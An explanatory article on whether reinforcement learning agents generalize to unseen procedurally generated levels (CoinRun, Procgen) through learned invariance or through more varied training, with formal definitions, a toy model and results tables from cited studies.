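# Do generalization gains in reinforcement learning come from learned invariance or from more varied training?

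## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to generalize to new levels?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen), chooses an action and gets a reward, which is often zero. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action, and training shifts probability toward the actions that led to more reward. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode (one attempt from start to finish).

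Much of the field has trained and tested agents on the same environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with supervised learning, where researchers test models on examples held out of training. An agent can score well on one fixed game by memorizing a sequence of button presses, so a high score does not show that it has learned a skill. Agents trained on a limited set of levels usually score lower on new ones, and research on generalization tries to measure and reduce this gap.

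### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent controls a character who starts at the far left of the level and must reach a single coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches any of the obstacles in between, some of which move. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. The episode ends when the character dies, when it reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin. The agent sees only a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on its character.

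A level is one generated instance of the game, and the same random seed always produces the same level. The generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, then sets the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are $2^{32}$ possible seeds, about 4.3 billion, so researchers can train on some levels and still have a practically endless supply for testing.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, later made CoinRun the first game of Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose levels all come from generators of this kind. They also made CoinRun harder by removing the display of the character's velocity, which the 2019 experiments had painted into a corner of the image, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The coin is worth 10 in Procgen, so an agent with an average return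 of 7 completes about 70% of its levels.

The seed determines some features of a level that change what the agent should do, such as a chasm it has to jump. It also determines nuisance factors, such as the picture behind the platforms, which can change while the best action stays the same. An agent that has learned the game should cope with new arrangements of the features that affect the best action and ignore the nuisance factors. Training doesn't reward this directly, because the agent gets reward for reaching the coin on the training levels, however it does so.

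### Contexts and the generalization gap

A reinforcement learning problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. One CoinRun level fits this model, but modelling the whole game, with its billions of levels, requires a way to relate the levels to one another. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) did this by adding a hidden parameter, the context, that stays constant while the agent acts and determines both the dynamics and the rewards. Their example was a website dealing with a customer whose behaviour depends on factors the website doesn't initially know, such as age, location and device.

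Kirk and colleagues use a version of this idea that is now common in work on generalization. The full state is a pair $(s', c)$. The part $s'$ changes from step to step (where the character stands, where the enemies are), while the context $c$ stays fixed throughout an episode. The context may affect the starting state, the dynamics, the rewards and how states look on the screen. Choosing one value of $c$ reduces the family to a single Markov decision process, which is one level. In Procgen the context is the seed, which determines the layout, colours and enemy positions. The agent observes the resulting images but never the seed itself.

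Suppose training uses $N$ contexts $c_1, \dots, c_N$, and the test draws contexts from a distribution $p(c)$. Write $R(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the level with context $c$. Then

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i), \qquad J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[R(\pi, c)\big],$$

and the generalization gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

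The test is zero-shot: the agent plays the new levels with no further training on them.

A gap can appear even when the $N$ training levels are random draws from $p(c)$, because training selects the policy for its score on those particular levels. If the policy were fixed before the levels were drawn, the expected gap would be zero. A trick that works only on the training levels, such as recognizing a level by its backdrop and repeating the jumps that worked last time, raises $J_{\text{train}}$ but adds almost nothing to $J_{\text{test}}$. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that even with training contexts drawn from the test distribution, a limited $N$ typically yields an overfitted policy.

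### Why a small gap can mislead

The gap between training and test scores can be small because an agent plays poorly on both sets of levels. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that presses buttons at random will have a gap near zero. Cobbe and colleagues found that poor play on both sets was the only reason for the small gap in some Procgen games.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, put numbers on the problem by running a uniformly random policy on the same levels as the trained agents. The agents had trained on 200 levels, and the test used 100 others. Some of the average returns were:

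| Game and training length | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap | Random play, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, 8 million steps | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.28 |
| StarPilot, 8 million steps | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 |
| StarPilot, 25 million steps | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| Heist, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |
| Heist, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.15 |

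The CoinRun agents have almost no gap between training and unseen levels, mostly because they have not learned very much, and they fail on more than four levels in ten. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the gap grows from roughly nothing to 2.11 while return on unseen levels rises by half, so ranking the agents by gap alone would favor the worse ones. The worst case is Heist, a maze with locks and keys, where agents get much better on their training levels with the longer runs but remain no better than random play on new ones.

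These results come from a single-author preprint that used modest computing power, and the agents trained for 8 million steps are weaker than those produced by standard Procgen training. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game, while the shorter ones used 16, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training length. These limitations don't change how a gap is calculated from training and test scores. The Heist result probably isn't specific to this set-up, since Keshari reads the corresponding test curve from 2020 as also ending near 2.

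A measured gap also depends on how hard each set of levels is and how the agent chooses its actions at test time, and papers often leave both unstated. On Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the unseen ones, a gap of 0.39 for a policy that has learned nothing. That difference is within sampling error, as some published gaps presumably are. At test time, the agent can sample from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable action. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on unseen levels when Keshari sampled their actions and 0.60 when he took the most probable one, while random play scored 1.17.

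Since $J_{\text{test}} = J_{\text{train}} - \text{Gap}$, a method can improve play on new levels by raising training return, shrinking the gap, or both. But it can also shrink the gap just by making the agent worse on its training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by test return first and the gap second.

### The Procgen protocol

Most of the evidence on generalization across levels comes from Procgen, and most of it follows the protocol Cobbe and colleagues set in 2020. Each of the 16 games has an easy and a hard setting. The agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps on easy, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps on hard. The baseline training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of play, makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. The agent is then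 tested on levels drawn from the full distribution at the same difficulty.

The size of the hard training set was chosen to be near the point where agents begin to generalize, which leaves a large generalization gap for new methods to close. Closing that gap by adding levels alone took as many as 10,000 levels in some games. The easy setting exists mainly to reduce computation. In 2020, training on one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor in the hard setting and about 3 in the easy setting, so many later papers report only easy results.

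Raw returns do not average sensibly across games, because a perfect score is 10 in CoinRun and 40 in BigFish. The protocol rescales them to a normalized return,

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

and reports the mean over the 16 games. $R_{\max}$ is the best achievable score or an estimate of it. $R_{\min}$ comes from a policy trained with its observations masked out, in effect a blind player, and so marks what an agent can get without looking. For CoinRun the two constants are 5 and 10. A blind agent, in other words, already reaches the coin about half the time. On this scale the CoinRun agents in the table above score only $(5.72 - 5)/(10 - 5) \approx 0.14$, and random play comes out at −0.34. They were clearly better than chance, and only a little better than blind.

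The protocol has hardly changed since. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on the first 200 easy levels and tests on all easy levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the same 200 and tests on levels from number 200 onward. The second test excludes the training levels, but with so many possible seeds, the two should produce nearly the same results.

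The protocol cannot vary one factor at a time. Changing the seed changes layout, artwork and enemies together, and neighbouring seeds produce unrelated levels. Kirk and colleagues criticize purely seed-based benchmarks for this reason, since the experimenter can control little beyond the number of training levels. To test whether an agent copes with a new backdrop in particular, the experimenter has to modify the level generator.

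### Two explanations of the same gain

Researchers have raised return on unseen Procgen levels in many ways. Three families of method come up again and again:

- Augmentation alters the observations during training, for example by cropping them, recolouring them or covering patches of them, so that the agent sees more varied pictures.
- Regularization puts a constraint on training that is meant to reduce overfitting, such as a penalty on large network weights, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each update.
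- Network scaling enlarges the policy network, for instance by doubling or quadrupling the number of channels in each layer.

Suppose one of these methods raises a CoinRun agent's score on unseen levels from 6 to 8. The gain may come from invariance, meaning the agent has learned to ignore things that do not matter, such as the backdrop, when it chooses an action. It could also come from training diversity, meaning the agent has met more of what the test contains and does well on new levels because they resemble something it has already practised on. These explanations are hard to separate when the method is augmentation, such as cropping images. Kirk and colleagues observe that one can view augmented images as extra training data or as a way of forcing the network to give the same output for different versions of one scene.

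Both explanations could be true, since varied training may be how an agent learns to ignore the backdrop. The ordinary Procgen score is also a poor way to distinguish them, because training and test levels come from the same generator. An agent that ignores backdrops can therefore get the same return as one that was trained on enough of them.

Learned invariance and varied training lead to different expectations when the agent meets something that the level generator does not produce. Kirk and colleagues give an example with two factors. An agent trains with friction anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is within what the agent trained on. Setting both to 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way, and friction of 1.1 with gravity of 1.5 is outside the training range altogether. For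 that last kind of test, they see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning policy to generalize correctly unless the method includes prior knowledge or the agent can adapt during the test. If a method's gain came from more varied training, there is little reason to expect the gain to persist in such a test. An agent that has learned to ignore a factor has a better chance when only that factor takes a new value.

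Deployment tends to be a test of this kind. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) argues that where new data is expensive, agents must train in simulators learned from existing data, and that because these simulators are always approximate, some mismatch with the real world is inevitable. Domain randomization, a common response, explicitly relies on coverage. Engineers vary the simulator widely in the hope that real conditions fall within the range it covers. This can work well when the range of real conditions is known. When it isn't, a benchmark gain from coverage offers much weaker assurance than the same gain from invariance, and the score alone does not show which one produced it.

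## How does an invariant policy differ from one that has seen enough?

Split the context of a level into two parts, $c = (z, n)$. The relevant part $z$ contains everything that can change which action is best, such as where the platforms and enemies are. The nuisance part $n$ contains the nuisance factors, such as the backdrop. Let $o(z, n)$ be the picture the agent sees. (The picture also depends on where the character stands at that moment, which stays the same in every comparison below.) A policy $\pi$ is invariant to $n$ if changing the nuisance part alone leaves its action probabilities unchanged:

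$$\pi(a \mid o(z, n)) = \pi(a \mid o(z, n')) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

A CoinRun agent that jumps with probability 0.9 at the edge of a chasm when the background is a desert should jump with the same probability at that edge when the background is a forest.

Agents can violate this equation even when the underlying game never changes. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) isolates that case with families of environments that share the same dynamics and differ only in what the agent observes. According to the summary in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each observation combines useful features with decorative ones, and the decorative ones vary between environments. The 2019 paper proves that, for a one-step control problem with a quadratic cost, gradient descent from random starting weights must leave a generalization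 gap.

An agent can meet the definition of invariance and still play badly. One that presses buttons at random is perfectly invariant to both the backdrop and the chasm. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, found something similar in image classifiers. When they rotated an image, the output probabilities of untrained networks changed less than those of trained networks. They suspect that an untrained network responds very little to its input. A measurement of invariance is therefore informative only alongside the return.

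Trained networks usually satisfy the equation only approximately. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) measured how far classifiers were from satisfying it by comparing the outputs for an image and for its transformed copy. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The same measure works for a policy because a policy outputs a distribution over actions.

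### Three strengths of invariance

The equation can hold over a narrow range of nuisance values or a wide one. Suppose an agent has trained on a cave layout with blue and red backdrops, and on a forest layout with a green backdrop only. There are three things one might check in the cave:

- whether the agent acts the same with the blue and red backdrops, both of which it has met there
- whether it still acts the same with the green backdrop, which it knows only from the forest
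- whether it still acts the same with a purple backdrop, which it has never met anywhere.

These are invariance over seen values, over unseen combinations of seen values, and over new values. They roughly match the three tests in Kirk and colleagues' friction and gravity example, which are called interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues also rank new values as easier to handle when the factor has a natural order, like the number of enemies, than when it is an unordered choice, like a set of backdrop pictures.

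A policy can have the strongest kind of invariance without varied training. Kirk and colleagues note that if the designer knows colour is irrelevant, removing it from the image before processing is enough. The policy is then invariant to every hue, including those absent from the training levels. This is one of the clearest cases of invariance without training diversity, but the designer must know in advance which factor is irrelevant.

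### A toy case with layouts and colours

A hypothetical game has 1,000 layouts and 10 colours, and colour never affects the best action. The 10,000 layout-colour pairs are all equally likely in both training and testing. The agent trains on $N$ levels drawn independently, so repeats are possible.

One policy memorizes a separate solution for each layout-colour pair, and can only complete a test level if it has met that exact pair. Another memorizes a solution for each layout and ignores colour. If an item turns up in one draw with probability $p$, the chance that it is missing from all $N$ draws is $(1-p)^N$, so the expected share of test levels covered is

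$$1 - (1-p)^N,$$

with $p = 1/10{,}000$ for the policy that memorizes pairs and $p = 1/1{,}000$ for the one that ignores colour.

| Training levels | Memorizes pairs | Memorizes layouts, ignores colour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 34 points |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | 68 points |
| 20,000 | 86% | 100% | 14 points |
| 50,000 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |

Invariance multiplies the effective number of training levels. The colour-blind policy covers as much of the game after 2,000 levels as the other policy does after 20,000. The exchange rate, meaning the number of extra training levels that would give the same gain as ignoring colour, is therefore 18,000 at that point. The ratio of ten to one is very nearly the same at every $N$.

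The benefit in percentage points, by contrast, rises to a peak of about 70 near 2,560 levels and then falls toward zero, even though the colour-blind policy is exactly as invariant at 50,000 levels as at 500. The gain is small with few levels because there is little coverage to multiply, and it is small again with many because the other policy has already seen nearly everything. Two research groups could therefore study this same invariance with different numbers of levels and correctly report gains of 68 points and 1 point. If a published augmentation result shows a gain that shrinks as levels are added, the invariance may still be real.

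The difference column is the share of test levels that show a familiar layout in a colour the agent has never seen with that layout. By 500 levels the agent has almost certainly seen all ten colours somewhere, so the entire gain comes from new combinations of familiar layouts and colours. The test contains no new colours, so the scores don't measure how either policy would handle one.

Suppose the policy that memorizes pairs trains with augmentation that recolours every training level in all ten colours. It still stores ten separate solutions per layout, but its coverage becomes 39%, 86%, 100% and 100%, identical to the colour-blind policy. It also satisfies the invariance equation on every layout it has trained on. No test that uses only the original ten colours can distinguish the two policies by score. An eleventh colour would, because the colour-blind policy would perform as before and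 the memorizing policy would have no stored solution to use.

The toy case is harsher than real training because neither policy can handle an unfamiliar layout. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, contrasts memorizing multiplication tables with learning how to multiply, which works for new pairs of numbers. A CoinRun agent presumably learns something in between, so it can jump over a chasm it hasn't seen before but does better on chasms that resemble those it trained on.

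### When the two explanations coincide

If training varies every factor independently over the full range the test can contain, an agent with unlimited data meets every combination of $z$ and $n$. When each situation has a single best action, an optimal agent must take that action whatever the backdrop, so it satisfies the invariance equation over the whole tested range. Coverage alone produced this invariance, so here the two explanations describe the same behaviour.

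A small exception is that an optimal policy need not be invariant when two routes to the coin are equally good. The agent could take the upper route when the background is a desert and the lower one when it is a forest.

The two explanations predict different results when any of the conditions fails. With limited data, some combinations of factors are missing from training, and an invariant policy handles them while a memorizing one doesn't. If two factors go together in every training level, adding more such levels never supplies the missing combinations. Training also doesn't cover test values outside its range.

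Training usually covers only a small share of the possible combinations, because their number grows quickly with each added factor. If the toy game had three nuisance factors with ten values each, instead of one, there would be a million combinations of layout and factor values. A set of 10,000 training levels would include about 1% of those combinations but more than 99.9% of the layouts, which are all that a policy ignoring the three factors needs to have seen. So if an agent did well on new levels after this training, memorizing exact combinations could not be the reason. The diversity explanation would have to be that the agent had trained on levels similar enough to each test level for its network to interpolate between them.

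### What augmentation and invariance provably buy

The main theoretical results come from supervised learning, where a network $f$ learns to predict a label $Y$ from an input $X$. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, consider a group of transformations $g$, such as rotations, and assume that the data distribution itself is invariant:

$$P(gX, Y) = P(X, Y).$$

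The guarantees depend on the assumption that transforming an input changes neither its label nor its probability. In the toy game, this means that colour is irrelevant and that every colour is equally common with every layout. The guarantees therefore don't apply when a nuisance factor is correlated with a relevant one in the data.

Lyle and colleagues first treat augmentation as averaging the training loss over all transformed copies of each example. For any fixed network, this average has the same expected value as the ordinary loss and the same or lower variance. In the toy game, the ordinary loss varies with which layouts happened to be in the training set and which colours they came in. Averaging over all ten colours removes the variance due to colour but not the variance due to layout. Augmentation therefore provably gives a less noisy estimate of how well the network will do, and less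 noisy gradients to train on.

Lyle and colleagues prove that training on augmented data gives an invariant model when the model is linear and the loss is strictly convex, but that result doesn't extend to the nonlinear networks used in deep learning. They demonstrated the failure with networks trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (FashionMNIST), augmented with 90-degree rotations. The networks learned to give similar predictions for all four orientations of images like those they had trained on. But as the digit network's predictions came to vary less across rotations of digits, they varied more across rotations of clothes.

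Moskalev and colleagues found that networks trained with rotation augmentation can give the right answer in every orientation while relying on different features in each. They compared a small network trained this way with one whose architecture guarantees rotation invariance. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 94.0% and 94.6%. They then mapped which pixels each prediction depended on and rotated the maps to a common orientation. The similarity between maps was 0.17 for the augmented network and 1.00 for the one with built-in invariance. The augmented network had, in effect, learned a separate set of features for each orientation, much like the recoloured memorizer in the toy game. Its invariance also declined quickly when Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended images of clothing into the digits.

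Kvinge and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. On unfamiliar images, the internal features of their augmented networks were far more invariant to rotation than those of untrained networks, and only slightly less so than those of networks with built-in rotation symmetry. They conclude that learned invariance generalizes mildly, but warn that apparent invariance on very unfamiliar images might just be insensitivity. They measured internal features of convolutional networks, while Lyle and colleagues measured outputs of fully connected networks, which probably explains some of the disagreement. It seems reasonable to expect some invariance to carry over to new inputs, but not to rely on it without measuring it.

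Building the invariance in gives stronger guarantees. In feature averaging, the simplest version that Lyle and colleagues analyse, one runs the network on every transformed copy of the input and averages the outputs:

$$f^\circ(x) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(gx)].$$

The result is invariant for any input, familiar or not, as long as the average covers every transformation. With a convex loss, its expected error is never higher than that of the original network. It also improves a PAC-Bayes bound, which is a ceiling on error on new data that holds with high probability. The ceiling depends on the training error and on a complexity term for how far training has moved the network from its starting assumptions. Averaging turns all functions that differ only in how they treat the nuisance factor into a single function, so the complexity term can only stay the same or fall. Writing $B$ for the bound,

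$$B_{\text{averaging}} \le B_{\text{augmentation}} = B_{\text{plain training}}.$$

Augmentation may still help despite the equality, because a tighter bound for it exists but takes too much computation to evaluate. These are all upper bounds, so the actual errors may be ordered differently.

In one experiment, the network with the smaller error bound also had the lower test error. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to classify household objects from laser scans, which are lists of points whose order carries no information. An ordinary fully connected network reached a training error of 0.2% and a test error of 65%. A network that ignores the order of the points had a much higher training error, 24%, but a much lower test error, 24.5%. Its error bound was 0.53, while the fully connected network's was 1.75, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. A third network, invariant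 to only some reorderings, had a test error of 24.8%, so most of the benefit didn't require complete invariance.

### Coverage as a route to invariance

These theorems assume independent examples from a fixed distribution, while a reinforcement learning agent's own actions determine what data it collects. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by starting after training has finished. They use policy distillation, in which a fresh network learns to copy the trained agent's actions on a stored set of states. Their theory covers games where the best action stays the same under a full group of transformations, but training includes only a subgroup. If the trained agent is optimal on its training levels, the return that an ensemble of $M$ such copies loses on test levels, compared with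 the best possible policy, is with high probability at most

$$K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{M}}\right).$$

$K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the game, the network and the data. The term of interest, $\kappa$, is the distance from the worst-covered transformation to the nearest one in training. The proof also assumes infinitely wide networks and smooth dynamics and rewards, so it is better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of any effect.

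The idea was tested with a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The arm's shoulder sits at one of only two, four or eight evenly spaced angles around the target in training, but can sit at any angle in testing. For rotations of the plane, $\kappa = 2\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the largest angle between a test position and the nearest training position.

| Training angles | $\kappa$ for plane rotations | Training return | Test return |
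|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

All three copies do equally well on the angles they trained on, but they differ in how well they handle the angles in between. The theory attributes this difference to the policy becoming closer to invariant as training covers the circle more densely, so in this account diversity and invariance are compatible explanations, with diverse training as the means of getting invariance.

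Two further results complicate the attribution. With four training angles, averaging 100 copies instead of using one raised test return from 0.78 to 0.98. The copies learned from the same data, so wider coverage can't explain the gain. It could come from invariance, which the theory predicts for large ensembles, or from averaging out errors of all kinds. In a harder version, where the arm's starting pose also varied between levels, Weltevrede and colleagues added data from extra poses chosen to complete the rotational symmetry. Test return rose from 0.39 to 0.48 with these poses and to 0.49 with randomly chosen ones. If the symmetry itself were responsible for the improvement, the poses that completed it should have helped more than random ones.

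### Invariance to a factor that matters

An agent can also ignore too much. If two situations call for different actions and the policy treats them the same, it must get at least one of them wrong some of the time. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so adding mirrored images without changing the actions would teach the agent to run away from the coin about as often as toward it. Similarly, Moskalev and colleagues had to drop the digit 9 from their experiments because a rotated 9 can look like a 6.

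This kind of harm can be hard to notice when training levels are scarce. Suppose colour matters in the toy game, with the left fork leading to the coin in five of the colours and the right fork in the other five. The colour-blind policy learns one route per layout, so it completes only half of the test levels whose layouts it knows. It completes 20% of all test levels after training on 500 levels, 43% after 2,000, and 50% after 20,000 or more. The policy that memorizes pairs completes 5% after 500, 18% after 2,000 and 86% after 20,000, rising to 99% with more levels. The colour-blind policy scores better until about 6,900 training levels, even though no amount of training can correct its mistake of ignoring colour. A method could therefore score better on a benchmark with a small training set by discarding information that the agent needs.

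A related risk is that forcing invariance to a genuine nuisance factor can lower accuracy. Moskalev and colleagues penalized any difference between a network's outputs for an image and its rotated copy. The pixel maps then matched across orientations with a similarity of 0.95, and invariance held up much better on unfamiliar images. But accuracy fell from 94.0% to 87.9%, and when they used sideways shifts instead of rotations, it fell from 96.2% to 93.1%. The penalized networks had become less sensitive to every change in the input, including the changes that distinguish one digit from another. Moskalev and colleagues proved only that sensitivity can't increase in a linear network, but they measured the decrease in nonlinear networks for both rotations and shifts.

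## How much of the gap do extra training levels close on their own?

In CoinRun, extra training levels close nearly all of the generalization gap. For their 2019 paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and another on an unlimited supply, with a new random level each episode. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with freshly generated training sets and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. They ran it with two networks, a small one with three convolutional layers and the deeper IMPALA-CNN, which later became the default for Procgen.

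The table gives the percentage of levels completed. The second column is a rough estimate of how many times the agent played each level. It is 2 million episodes divided by the size of the training set, because the agent with unlimited levels encountered about 2 million levels.

| Training levels | Visits per level | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
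|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 250 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 125 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the small network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The gap between its scores on training and unseen levels shrinks from 33 points to less than 2 as the finite training sets grow, but about a third of that reduction comes from the agent getting worse on its training levels. The deeper network's training score hardly falls, so its gap shrinks almost entirely because it plays better on unseen levels.

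Both networks reach 67% with 100 training levels. In the later Procgen version, a blind agent completes about half the levels. If that also holds in this version, 100 levels take an agent only about a third of the way from blind play to perfect play.

At the other end of the table, where training levels are unlimited, the gap has to vanish because the agent plays nearly every training episode on a level it has never seen. Its training return therefore measures how well it plays new levels, whether or not its policy is invariant. The informative parts of the curve are how high the return on unseen levels rises and how many training levels that takes.

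Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 16 Procgen games in the hard setting. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, using four seeds. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. According to OpenAI's post announcing the suite, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels in every game before they could generalize to new levels at all.

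In a more extreme version, the agents always met the same levels in the same order, much as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels in most games but rarely got past the twentieth. Cobbe and colleagues then shuffled the levels at test time and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Why training return can rise as levels are added

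In many Procgen games, training return starts to rise again once the training set is large enough. One would expect it to fall as the set grows, as training performance usually does in supervised learning, because a larger set is harder to memorize.

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game in which the agent explores a larger level and collects several coins while avoiding monsters. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting all of them gives a bonus of 9. Agents trained for 2 billion steps, and the returns below are averages over three seeds.

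| Training levels | Training return | Return on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The gap is gone by 25,600 levels, but return on unseen levels then rises by another 30%. Since the gap had already closed, this later gain comes from the agents getting better at the game overall. The agents also hadn't finished learning. With unlimited levels, training converged only after about 6 billion steps, at a return of about 20, so part of the benefit of extra levels may be faster learning rather than a better final policy.

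Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training return to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels vary in difficulty, so a training set contains both easy and hard levels, though nobody has ordered them. An agent can learn a general skill on the easy levels, such as timing a jump over a monster, and then use it on the harder ones. They argue that with more levels, the agent is more likely to learn skills that transfer between training levels, which raises its return on the training set too.

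In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of exploration. They picked one hard level in each of eight games and trained PPO on that level alone. A random agent almost never finds reward on these levels, and PPO's average return was still zero after 200 million steps. In a large training set, some levels are easy enough to complete by luck, so the agent gets some reward to learn from.

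The level-count experiments didn't test the curriculum explanation directly, since they never varied the mix of difficulties separately from the number of levels. Later work gives it some indirect support. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) kept the training set fixed but chose which levels to play next by estimating how much the agent could still learn from them. This method improved generalization in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. Changing how often the agent practises on each level can therefore raise return on unseen levels, even without new training levels.

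Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested the value of easy levels more directly by training simulated four-legged robots on randomly generated terrain. On test terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, the Go1 robot succeeded 35% of the time after training at full difficulty, 62% after training on nearly flat terrain, 61% after training on a random mixture of difficulties, and 62% after training with an adaptive curriculum. The curriculum kept the same 256 terrains throughout and made each one harder or easier depending on the robot's progress. Easier training levels alone accounted for almost all of the gain.

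Coverage could explain some of this, because nearly flat terrain resembles the test terrain more than full-difficulty terrain does. But the adaptive curriculum also did significantly better on full-difficulty terrain, which is what the first group had trained on. That is hard to explain by coverage and fits the idea that easier levels help an agent learn harder ones. The effect didn't appear on Spot, another of the five robots, where success at a quarter of full difficulty stayed between 14% and 17% under all four kinds of training.

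This argument is incomplete for Procgen, because a set of 10,000 levels has about the same share of easy levels as a set of 100 from the same generator. The larger set might still make a better curriculum if it leaves fewer gaps in the range of difficulty. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems of mixed difficulty, including multiplication of numbers of different lengths. When the difficulties formed a smooth range, progress on easier problems made slightly harder ones learnable. When there were large jumps between difficulties, training stalled for long periods. A similar process seems plausible in platform games such as CoinRun, but they are very different from multiplication.

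### Simpler games don't always need fewer levels

MiniGrid is a family of gridworlds where an agent walks between rooms, opens doors and picks up objects. The agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch of cells, described by object type and colour rather than by pixels. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that 1,000 training levels were enough for similar returns on training and unseen levels in four MiniGrid tasks. They compared this result with published curves for two Procgen games, Ninja and Climber, where closing the gap takes more than 10,000 levels.

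Andres and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variability of Procgen levels. They suggest that a larger training set helps partly because the agent may have already trained on levels similar to the test levels, which is the diversity explanation. However, the agents were also trained differently. The Procgen agents used PPO for 200 million steps, while the MiniGrid agents combined imitation learning with an exploration bonus and trained for 10 to 20 million. The tenfold difference in the number of levels needed may therefore not be entirely due to the games.

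RandomMazes, another game from the 2019 paper, looks very simple but needs far more training levels than CoinRun to close the gap. Its square mazes are between 3 and 25 cells wide and contain only walls, empty space, a goal and the agent. Cobbe and colleagues measured a gap of 24 points with 1,000 levels and 12 points with 16,000, and it took between 64,000 and 128,000 levels to disappear completely. Making the images smaller didn't reduce the overfitting much. They suspect that memory is the difficulty, because the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it and has to remember where it has been.

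### Level-count curves from 2025 and 2026

Many newer Procgen papers use a fixed number of training levels, as *Impoola* (2025) does with 200 on easy and 1,000 on hard, so they don't plot generalization against the number of levels. Recent plots of this kind come mostly from other tasks.

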